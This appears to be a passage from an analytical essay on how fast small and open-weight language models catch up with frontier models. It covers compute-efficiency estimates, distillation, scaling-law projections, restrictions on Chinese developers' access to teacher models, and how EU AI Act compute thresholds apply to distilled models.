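Test scores are another weak point. Some developers add exercises resembling the test questions to their training data, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate scores. A trend line through the record-holding models is especially sensitive to this, because an inflated score is more likely to set a record. The rate of improvement also depends on the test. Li found almost no improvement over time among models of the same size on questions about obscure facts.

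One result seems to count against the downward reading. Xiao and colleagues compared five pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its original. They suspect developers trained the others too little after compressing them. However, the table shows that smaller models can have lower density even when training stays the same, so a lower density doesn't show that compression worked badly.

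### Catch-up by training compute

An analysis from December 2025 measured catch-up by training compute instead of model size. It combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for about 80 models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, the analyst selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them.

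The compute needed to reach a given score fell by between 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. A weighted average of the logarithms gave about 60-fold a year, while the median was 16-fold. Also considering other studies, the analyst expected about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

The 30,000-fold figure shows how easily one model can distort such a line. xAI's Grok 3, the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, took a huge amount of compute to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less, but training had not become that much more efficient in a week. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer estimate.

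The best-known older estimate is about 3-fold a year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. It is also meant to isolate the effect of better methods, whereas catch-up progress includes everything that later developers can take from earlier models, such as text written by a stronger model. Both figures could therefore be right.

Critics of the December estimate pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks, and that many have been trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the index when it reasoned at length and 41 when it did not. A reasoning model writes far more tokens before it answers, however, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets some of the saving in training compute.

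Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model generated so many more tokens that it cost more to use. Researchers at MIT who counted those extra tokens estimated that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for about 3-fold.

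One of the critics nevertheless agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up in training compute. The two sides' forecasts for the year to September 2026 were similar. The analyst expected a 20-fold fall at one level of ability, and the critic expected about 13-fold. Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale of its index, so newer models' scores can't be used directly to tell which forecast was more accurate.

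Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, obtained lower central figures. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare models that had taken different tests. They then described each model's capability as

capability = k · ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the data and methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, whose members differ mainly in scale. With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly Δb of 0.297 among frontier models, the factor is about 6.

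The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold a year, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1 to 50. Following the models with the best b at each date, rather than the most capable models, gives about 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

These figures leave out models known to be distilled, but including them changed the results little, so their exclusion explains little of why the figures are lower than the December estimate. Ho and colleagues also tracked the smallest training run at each level of capability. This more direct method gave a median of about 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 400, but they considered it less reliable than their main method. A fall of about 10-fold a year is compatible with all of these estimates, whereas 60-fold is above the range of Ho and colleagues' main estimates.

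### The best model for a given card or laptop

Holding the hardware fixed instead shows how far models that run at home lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models running on a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 almost eight months earlier, in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

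Newer data suggest a similar delay. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. It scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates using the method of Ho and colleagues. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind the frontier. This estimate is quite uncertain, because the small model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151.

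*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that runs at a usable speed on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. The table lists the leading models at the end of that period.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Memory | Score |
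|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 81 GB | 47 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB | 46 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 19 GB | 43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 17 GB | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | 63 GB | 33 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | about 4 billion | 14 GB | 31 |

The top model is a large one that fits on the laptop only because most of its parameters take up about 2 bits each, so its rank depends as much on quantization as on training. Qwen3.6 27B is better evidence of progress at a small size. It scored 46, while Llama 3 70B, the best choice for the same laptop two years earlier, scored 10 with more than twice as many parameters.

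The scores come from full-precision versions of the models, and storing a model at 4 bits typically lowers its score by 1 to 3 points. The article describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a 4.7-fold increase in intelligence, but a score of 40 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 20.

### Open-weight models are often large

People often cite the lag of open-weight models as evidence that small models keep up with the frontier, but that lag is shorter than the lag of small models. Epoch AI first estimated the open-weight lag at three months on its capabilities index. Its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

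Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each open model lagged behind the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier models had similar lags when their weights were released, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

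None of these models is small. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion. Their short lags show how quickly other companies can build a large model of similar ability, not how quickly that ability can be fitted into fewer parameters. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer.

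The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This difference is consistent with developers tuning their models for the tests they know, although the private tests may also cover harder or different skills.

Particular abilities can lag for longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in computer security than the four-month average for general capability. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, close to the general average.

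### Overtraining, better-matched data and distillation

Overtraining is an obvious reason why models of a given ability have become smaller, but with the re-fitted Chinchilla constants, it can shrink a compute-optimal model by a factor of at most 6.8. It also increases the training compute needed for a given loss, so something else must have improved to explain why these models also take less compute to train.

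Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to larger and better training datasets. Meta trained the first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned ones. Density on MMLU grew about 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT, which they attribute to more investment and more good open models for researchers to build on.

A machine-learning researcher argued in August 2026 that better data can mean data closer to the skills people test. Raw web pages contain plenty of gossip, news and forum chat but little advanced mathematics, so a model needs many parameters and a lot of text before it learns much of the mathematics. A much smaller model can learn mathematics, code and science if a developer fills the training data with them.

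On this view, mathematics is not especially hard for a language model to learn. Worked solutions follow a strict structure, so good models often predict them more accurately than blog posts. The researcher concluded that much of what looks like progress in AI comes from better-matched data, and that this is a large part of why tiny models now outperform huge ones from a few years ago.

The argument rests on experience of training models and includes no measurement of how much the data contributed. But it agrees with the planted-task experiments of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, in which smaller models needed to see a task more often before they learned it. It would also explain why small models have improved so much in mathematics and hardly at all on obscure facts, which few developers have reason to add to the training data. People can write better-matched data or select it from existing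 text without a large model, but developers often use large models for both.

Distillation is harder to assess because companies rarely say which models they distilled. The clearest evidence comes from comparing models of the same size. In Epoch AI's data on models with about 33 billion parameters, the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2024, and the model distilled from R1 scored 41 in January 2025.

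Distillation was not the only way to make such a gain. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from November 2024, reached 32 before R1 existed, and the full QwQ-32B reached 48 in March 2025. A large part of the improvement therefore came from reasoning training itself, which a developer can do with or without a teacher. The distilled model and both QwQ models also write longer answers than Qwen2.5 32B, so they use more compute per question although they are no larger.

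### Compute at the frontier, technique in small models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used statistics to separate the effect of compute from that of better techniques. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

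logit(score) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. All else equal, ten times as much training compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the company term captures lasting differences between developers, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers what is specific to one model.

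The table applies the equation to the rise in the best score, from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5. It also applies the equation to the fall in the compute needed to score at least 15%, between Google's Flan-UL2 and NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. All these scores are corrected for guessing.

| Contribution to the logit of the score | Best model | Smallest training run to score 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
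| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. In the second comparison, training compute fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company techniques contributed about equally to making up for the loss. If small developers are included, the fall is close to 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives the frontier, while better techniques mainly let developers build smaller, cheaper models with abilities that larger ones already had.

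The frontier result depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 operations. That seems high, since it is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later Grok 4. If the true figure were a twentieth of the estimate, compute would still account for 1.9 points of the 2.5-point gain under the same equation. Scale also remained the main factor when the researchers repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that source.

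A deeper problem is that the equation treats better techniques as equally beneficial at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of some important methods grows with compute. If so, the equation misattributes to scale some of the gains these methods produce at the frontier.

The 50-fold saving for the small model is much too high an estimate for a company that would have to train the original, larger model first. The compute counted for Minitron 4B is enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens, which covers the retraining after pruning but not the training of the original model.

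Mertens and colleagues count teacher models and good data as part of the "secret sauce", so their figures don't separate out distillation's contribution. In the paper's main results, Microsoft and NVIDIA have by far the largest advantages among well-known developers, each about 60 times as efficient as small developers. Microsoft's figure leaves out the compute that other models used to write part of the training text for its Phi models.

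However, efficiency also varies among models from the same company. With company and release period controlled for, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. On the hardest MATH problems, this gap was 186-fold, and shared progress cut the compute needed 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Both differences are consistent with some developers having deliberately trained their models for mathematics.

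The study leaves out reasoning models for lack of data on how much compute they use to answer. It therefore provides little evidence about the main source of small models' gains since late 2024.

### Did frontier models keep shrinking?

The size gap between small models and the frontier can also narrow because frontier models shrink. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that this happened after GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil estimated from speeds and prices that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

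Erdil gave four reasons. Demand had grown so quickly that running costs mattered more than before, which favored overtraining and distillation. Developers had moved from the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla law, which calls for smaller models. Reasoning models write many tokens for each one the user sees, so speed had become more valuable. Developers could also use compute to generate better training data instead of adding parameters.

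Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the change of scaling law could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so sharply again. Better hardware also makes larger models affordable. Larger models gain more from extra computation per answer, because a small model may lose track of a long argument or miss the more complex patterns in a hard problem. Erdil gave about an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow by less than a factor of 10 over three years.

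Open-weight models have since moved in the direction Erdil expected. By Erdil's account, the best ones in December 2024 had 70 billion and 123 billion parameters, while the leaders of 2026 have more than a trillion. But the older models used all their parameters for every token, and the new ones are mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, fewer than either of the 2024 models, so computation per token has not necessarily grown even though total size has grown about tenfold or more.

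The 80% forecast was mainly about closed models, whose developers have not published the sizes needed to check it. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about three times its figure for GPT-4. That much compute could train a larger model than GPT-4, or a smaller one on much more data. The corrected estimate of GPT-5.5's size, based on its recall of obscure facts, ranges from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion parameters, so the model could be larger or smaller than GPT-4. The three-year period of the 60% forecast began with the 2025 generation of models and ends in 2028.

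## What should a forecaster infer from strong small models?

A small model's high test score has two possible explanations. Models of that size may always have been capable of it, and earlier ones were trained less well. Or the small model may have had to learn the ability from a larger model that already had it. A forecaster can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right, but the two lead to different predictions about what small models could do without a larger one to learn from. This matters in practice because companies and governments can restrict access to the largest models.

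### Did the small model need a teacher?

Suppose a forecaster gives each explanation a 50% chance, then hears that an 8-billion-parameter model has matched last year's frontier model at programming. Its developer could have trained it on text from larger models, so the forecaster would have given this result, say, a 90% chance under either explanation. By Bayes' rule, each explanation still has a 50% chance.

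The same score would be much more informative if the developer had no help from a larger model. Suppose a forecaster starts out 50% confident that size was enough, and thinks success without help had a 90% probability if size was enough and a 10% probability if a large teacher was necessary. The forecaster's confidence that size was enough would then rise to 90%.

A controlled experiment would train small models of the same size and design on the same budget and vary only the teacher. The table shows how well each model should do under each of three hypotheses.

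| Teacher | Size was always enough | Any competent teacher will do | The teacher must be larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| A model of the same size | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| A much larger model | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The experiment needs a teacher of the student's own size because Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that teaching can help even when the teacher isn't larger. The model without a teacher should also get extra training compute, equal to what the other models use to run their teachers. Otherwise the taught models might perform better only because they used more compute.

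Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Busbridge and colleagues compared small models trained with and without teachers, but mainly by their loss on web text. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and distillation did much better. But both versions started from a model that Alibaba had already trained, possibly on some text from larger models.

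Training a model without a teacher gets harder every year because more web text is generated or edited by AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues analyzed 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026 in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

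Removing this text is difficult. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. Using only well-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, would help, but 12% of pages on those sites still contained AI text, compared with 27% on the least connected sites. The cleanest solution is to train every model in the experiment on pages collected before 2022. This would make the comparison between them fair, though the models would lack information about later events and software.

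The share of AI-written pages is also a poor measure of how much a model learns from them. Most of the growth came from poorly connected sites, which include many small businesses and personal pages. A model learns little mathematics from an AI-written page for a dog-walking service, but it can learn a lot from a small collection of worked solutions. A forecaster therefore can't correct for the problem by subtracting a quarter of a small model's ability.

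### When an ability appears and when it spreads

A forecaster may want to know when any model will first have an ability, or when the ability will be cheap and widely available. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) shows that better training methods make both happen sooner. They let the biggest spender reach new abilities (the performance effect), and they let developers with less money reach abilities that used to be too expensive (the access effect). By the time a second developer has the ability, the biggest spender usually has a more capable model.

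Reading scaling laws upward suits the first date. Before an ability exists, no large model has it, so there is nothing to read downward from. Reading downward suits the second date, which a forecaster can write as

date of spread = date of first appearance + log₂(N₁/N₂) × halving time

N₁ is the size of the first model with the ability, N₂ is the size of a model that counts as cheap, and the halving time is how long it takes for the required size to fall by half. For example, going from 1 trillion parameters to 4 billion takes about eight halvings. If each halving takes 3.5 months, the ability spreads about 28 months after it first appears. Doubling the halving time doubles the delay.

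Forecasts in both directions have weaknesses. Upward forecasts of particular abilities often fail, and new methods can produce an ability earlier than expected. DeepSeek's R1 doubled the AIME score of the earlier V3 with no more parameters, so a forecaster who extrapolated only from model size would have expected that score later than it came. Downward forecasts can't rely on the large model for timing, because it shows only that a network can have the ability, not how fast smaller models will acquire it. Forecasters have to estimate the halving time from the track record of small models, and the estimate holds only while developers keep finding improvements at the same rate.

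The formula also adds the errors of both forecasts. Someone who is a year wrong about when a capability first appears will be a year wrong about when it spreads, even if their estimate of the halving time is exactly right.

### A two-year projection

Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters has just acquired an ability. If the size needed for that ability halves every 3.5 months, as the Densing Law suggests, it will halve 6.9 times in two years, falling by a factor of 116 to about 9 billion parameters.

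The Chinchilla formula allows a much smaller reduction in model size. With the re-fitted constants, the smallest model that can match the loss of a compute-optimal 1-trillion-parameter model has about 150 billion parameters and would need unlimited training text. The projection falls below that size in less than ten months. The remaining 17-fold reduction has to come from factors the formula doesn't include, such as better data or a teacher.

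| Assumption | Parameters needed after two years |
|---|---|
| Size halves every 3.5 months | 9 billion |
| Size halves every 7 months | 93 billion |
| Only more training text of the same kind | at least 150 billion |
| Recall of obscure facts, at the measured rate of progress | about 620 billion |

We can roughly check the fastest rate against R1, which was released in January 2025 with 671 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 28 billion parameters should have matched it by May 2026. By then Google had released a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, which scored 82% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 72%. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500 it scored 91%, compared with R1's 97%. The projection held on the first test and narrowly missed on the second, although differences in how people ran the tests could explain the six-point gap.

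The projection fails for recall of obscure facts. On Li's questions, a model with 9 billion parameters should score about 31 points lower than one with 1 trillion. Two years of progress at the measured rate would recover only about 3 of those points, or 8 at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Matching the 1-trillion-parameter model's recall after two years would still take about 620 billion parameters at the measured rate, or about 290 billion at the upper end.

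A second study supports the link between size and recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 79% of the variation in recall. Llama models did better than expected for their size, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse. Training choices therefore matter too, and developers could probably raise the recall of some small models without adding parameters.

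Many useful tasks need both reasoning and facts. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, carry out procedures and handle language, and argues that better methods shrink only the last two groups. Suppose a task needs 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion store necessary facts. If the other 900 billion shrink to 8 billion in two years, the task still needs 108 billion, about twelve times as many as if all the parameters had shrunk at the same rate. Real networks don't divide their parameters this neatly, and a search tool can replace some stored facts. Even so, a forecaster should ask how much a task depends on recall before applying any halving time.

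### Will low-budget models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on a small fixed budget will eventually come close to the best models. Their argument relies on diminishing returns to compute and on hardware and methods that improve for everyone, and it doesn't depend on teacher models.

They start from a scaling law for compute-optimal models:

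L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155)

Two hypothetical developers each spend $1,000 on training in 2017, when, by the paper's estimate, that could still train a leading model. One keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Each year, a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The low-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold. The table shows values calculated from the paper's equations.

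| Year | Leader's budget | Low-budget loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 2020 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 2023 | $2.1 million | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 |
| 2026 | $94 million | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.105 |
| 2029 | $4.3 billion | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.061 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks because the leader has little reducible loss left, even though it is spending millions of times as much by the end. If loss falls more slowly with compute, as in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, the gap peaks after nine or ten years instead.

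A similar calculation for running models gives faster convergence. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that the effective size of the model a user can afford to run grows 9-fold a year, an estimate they base on falling prices. Eventually the user can afford to run the best model itself.

The evidence they had in 2025 was mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best cheap models were catching up with the best models overall. But when they grouped models by parameter count, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubted that their equations would apply to models that learn from reinforcement learning or from their own synthetic data, as most leading models now do.

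A small gap in loss can also correspond to a large gap in ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, showed that convergence depends on the performance measure. Any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, must converge in the long run as both developers' compute keeps growing. A score without a limit converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

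Success on long tasks illustrates the difference. If each step of a task fails with probability ε, a model has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps in a row. Here is how two models might compare at two dates:

| | Error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-budget model, now | 1% | 90% | 69 |
| Leader, now | 0.1% | 99% | 690 |
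| Low-budget model, later | 0.1% | 99% | 690 |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,000 |

The leader's advantage on the short task shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1, but its advantage in the length of tasks it can complete grows from 10-fold to 100-fold. Both comparisons are correct, and which one is useful depends on the job. Someone who checks an agent's work every ten steps will soon stop noticing the difference, but a user who wants to hand over a month of work will keep paying for the leader.

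Fogelson and colleagues add that a gap can grow for years before it eventually closes. They also assume that methods will keep spreading between developers. If leaders keep more of their improvements secret, catching up takes longer.

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether developers with far less compute than the leaders can make up the difference with greater efficiency. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined. Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if they help these developers more than the leaders, because an improvement that everyone adopts leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

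Smaller developers probably don't have an advantage in inventing better methods, since testing ideas takes a lot of compute and some methods work best at large scale. Copying the leaders' methods helps them, but the leaders also copy from others, and copying takes time. Academics needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

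Distillation is the most promising way for smaller developers to narrow the gap with the leaders, because the leaders have already paid to train the teacher models. Epoch AI guesses that it makes training several times as efficient, but the evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open research model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. If distillation made a smaller developer's training four times as efficient and did nothing for the leader, a tenfold gap would become 2.5-fold. The article therefore predicts that distillation will narrow the gap several times over but probably not close it, though a breakthrough could change this.

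These two arguments are compatible, because a developer can stay a constant distance behind the frontier for years while its cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. For a forecaster, the MIT argument is more useful for predicting when an existing ability will become cheap, and Epoch AI's for predicting who will lead in the next two or three years.

### What happens if developers lose their teachers?

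If small or low-budget models depend on teachers, forecasts about them also depend on who can use the strongest models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

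Anthropic concluded that the three companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in this conclusion because it sells one of those models and supports export controls. It also published no measurement of how much the exchanges had improved any model.

Dependence seems to have varied a lot. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's exchanges would total only 1.2 billion tokens, less than the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distill R1 into another model. But DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and a grade can be valuable even if it is short.

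Other evidence points to widespread use of American models as teachers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Late 2026 may provide something close to a natural experiment on how much teacher models matter. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. If teachers matter as much as Anthropic believes, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year.

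Another restriction arrived at the same time. On November 19, a US rule began to require licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power in overseas data centers. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses this computing power entirely. A slowdown in 2027 could therefore come from a lack of teacher models, a lack of chips, or both. The cause would be clearer if companies with plenty of chips but no access to American models also slowed down.

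Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, better design can produce some of the gains that people attribute to teacher models.

Estimates of catch-up progress give a rough idea of how much losing all teacher models would slow it. At 10-fold a year, the training compute needed for an ability falls 100-fold in two years. At 3-fold a year, the older estimate for better methods alone, the same fall takes about four years. Losing all teachers would probably add less than those two extra years, because the faster rate also reflects better data from other sources and tuning for benchmarks.

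Restrictions on access to the best models should also affect small models less than large ones. A company can still distill its own private models, so keeping the best one secret slows its rivals more than its own low-cost products. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and the best ones are only months behind the frontier. A small student may not even benefit from a stronger teacher, because of the capacity gap between them. A developer trying to match the frontier with a model of similar size can't substitute an open-weight teacher in the same way. The bigger risk to small models is indirect. If open-weight developers lose access to their own teachers, the best freely available teacher will gradually fall further behind the frontier.

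### Do rules based on training compute cover distilled models?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. A small student could have similar abilities to a model above the threshold while using far less compute, so whether the presumption applies to it depends largely on which compute counts toward its total.

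The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data if that data is not publicly accessible. This includes compute spent on text the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers don't have to count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a teacher model.

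The table applies these rules to a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, using Llama 3 405B as the teacher.

| How the developer makes the 8-billion-parameter model | Compute that counts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| Training partly on private text, chosen from 1 trillion tokens that the teacher wrote | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Training partly on the same text after someone has published it | 0.7 × 10^24 |
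| Pruning the teacher down to 8 billion parameters, then retraining | more than 38 × 10^24 |

The teacher's training compute is almost four times the threshold, but a student that starts from random parameters stays well below it unless the teacher generates more than 11 trillion tokens. Pruning is different because the guidelines also count the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model. Two equally capable small models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of how their developers transferred the ability.

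The rule for private synthetic data may also be hard to apply when the teacher belongs to another company, because calculating the compute requires knowing the teacher's size, which companies rarely publish. For a company's own models, the European Commission treats all development after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions that distillation blurs the boundary. A company's own distilled model may therefore share its teacher's obligations, while a model that a rival distills from the same teacher would count as separate.

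A compute threshold works best when an ability first appears and only developers with very large training runs can reach it, and less well once the ability spreads. Suppose an ability first takes 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^25. If the requirement falls 10-fold a year, new models with that ability can drop below the threshold after one year, and if it falls 3-fold a year, after about two. Fogelson and colleagues expect limits on compute to delay access to many abilities rather than prevent it. This is a particular problem when most of the danger comes from models reaching a fixed level of ability.

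Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model that is a year behind the frontier might not meet that standard, even if it can do everything that caused concern the year before.
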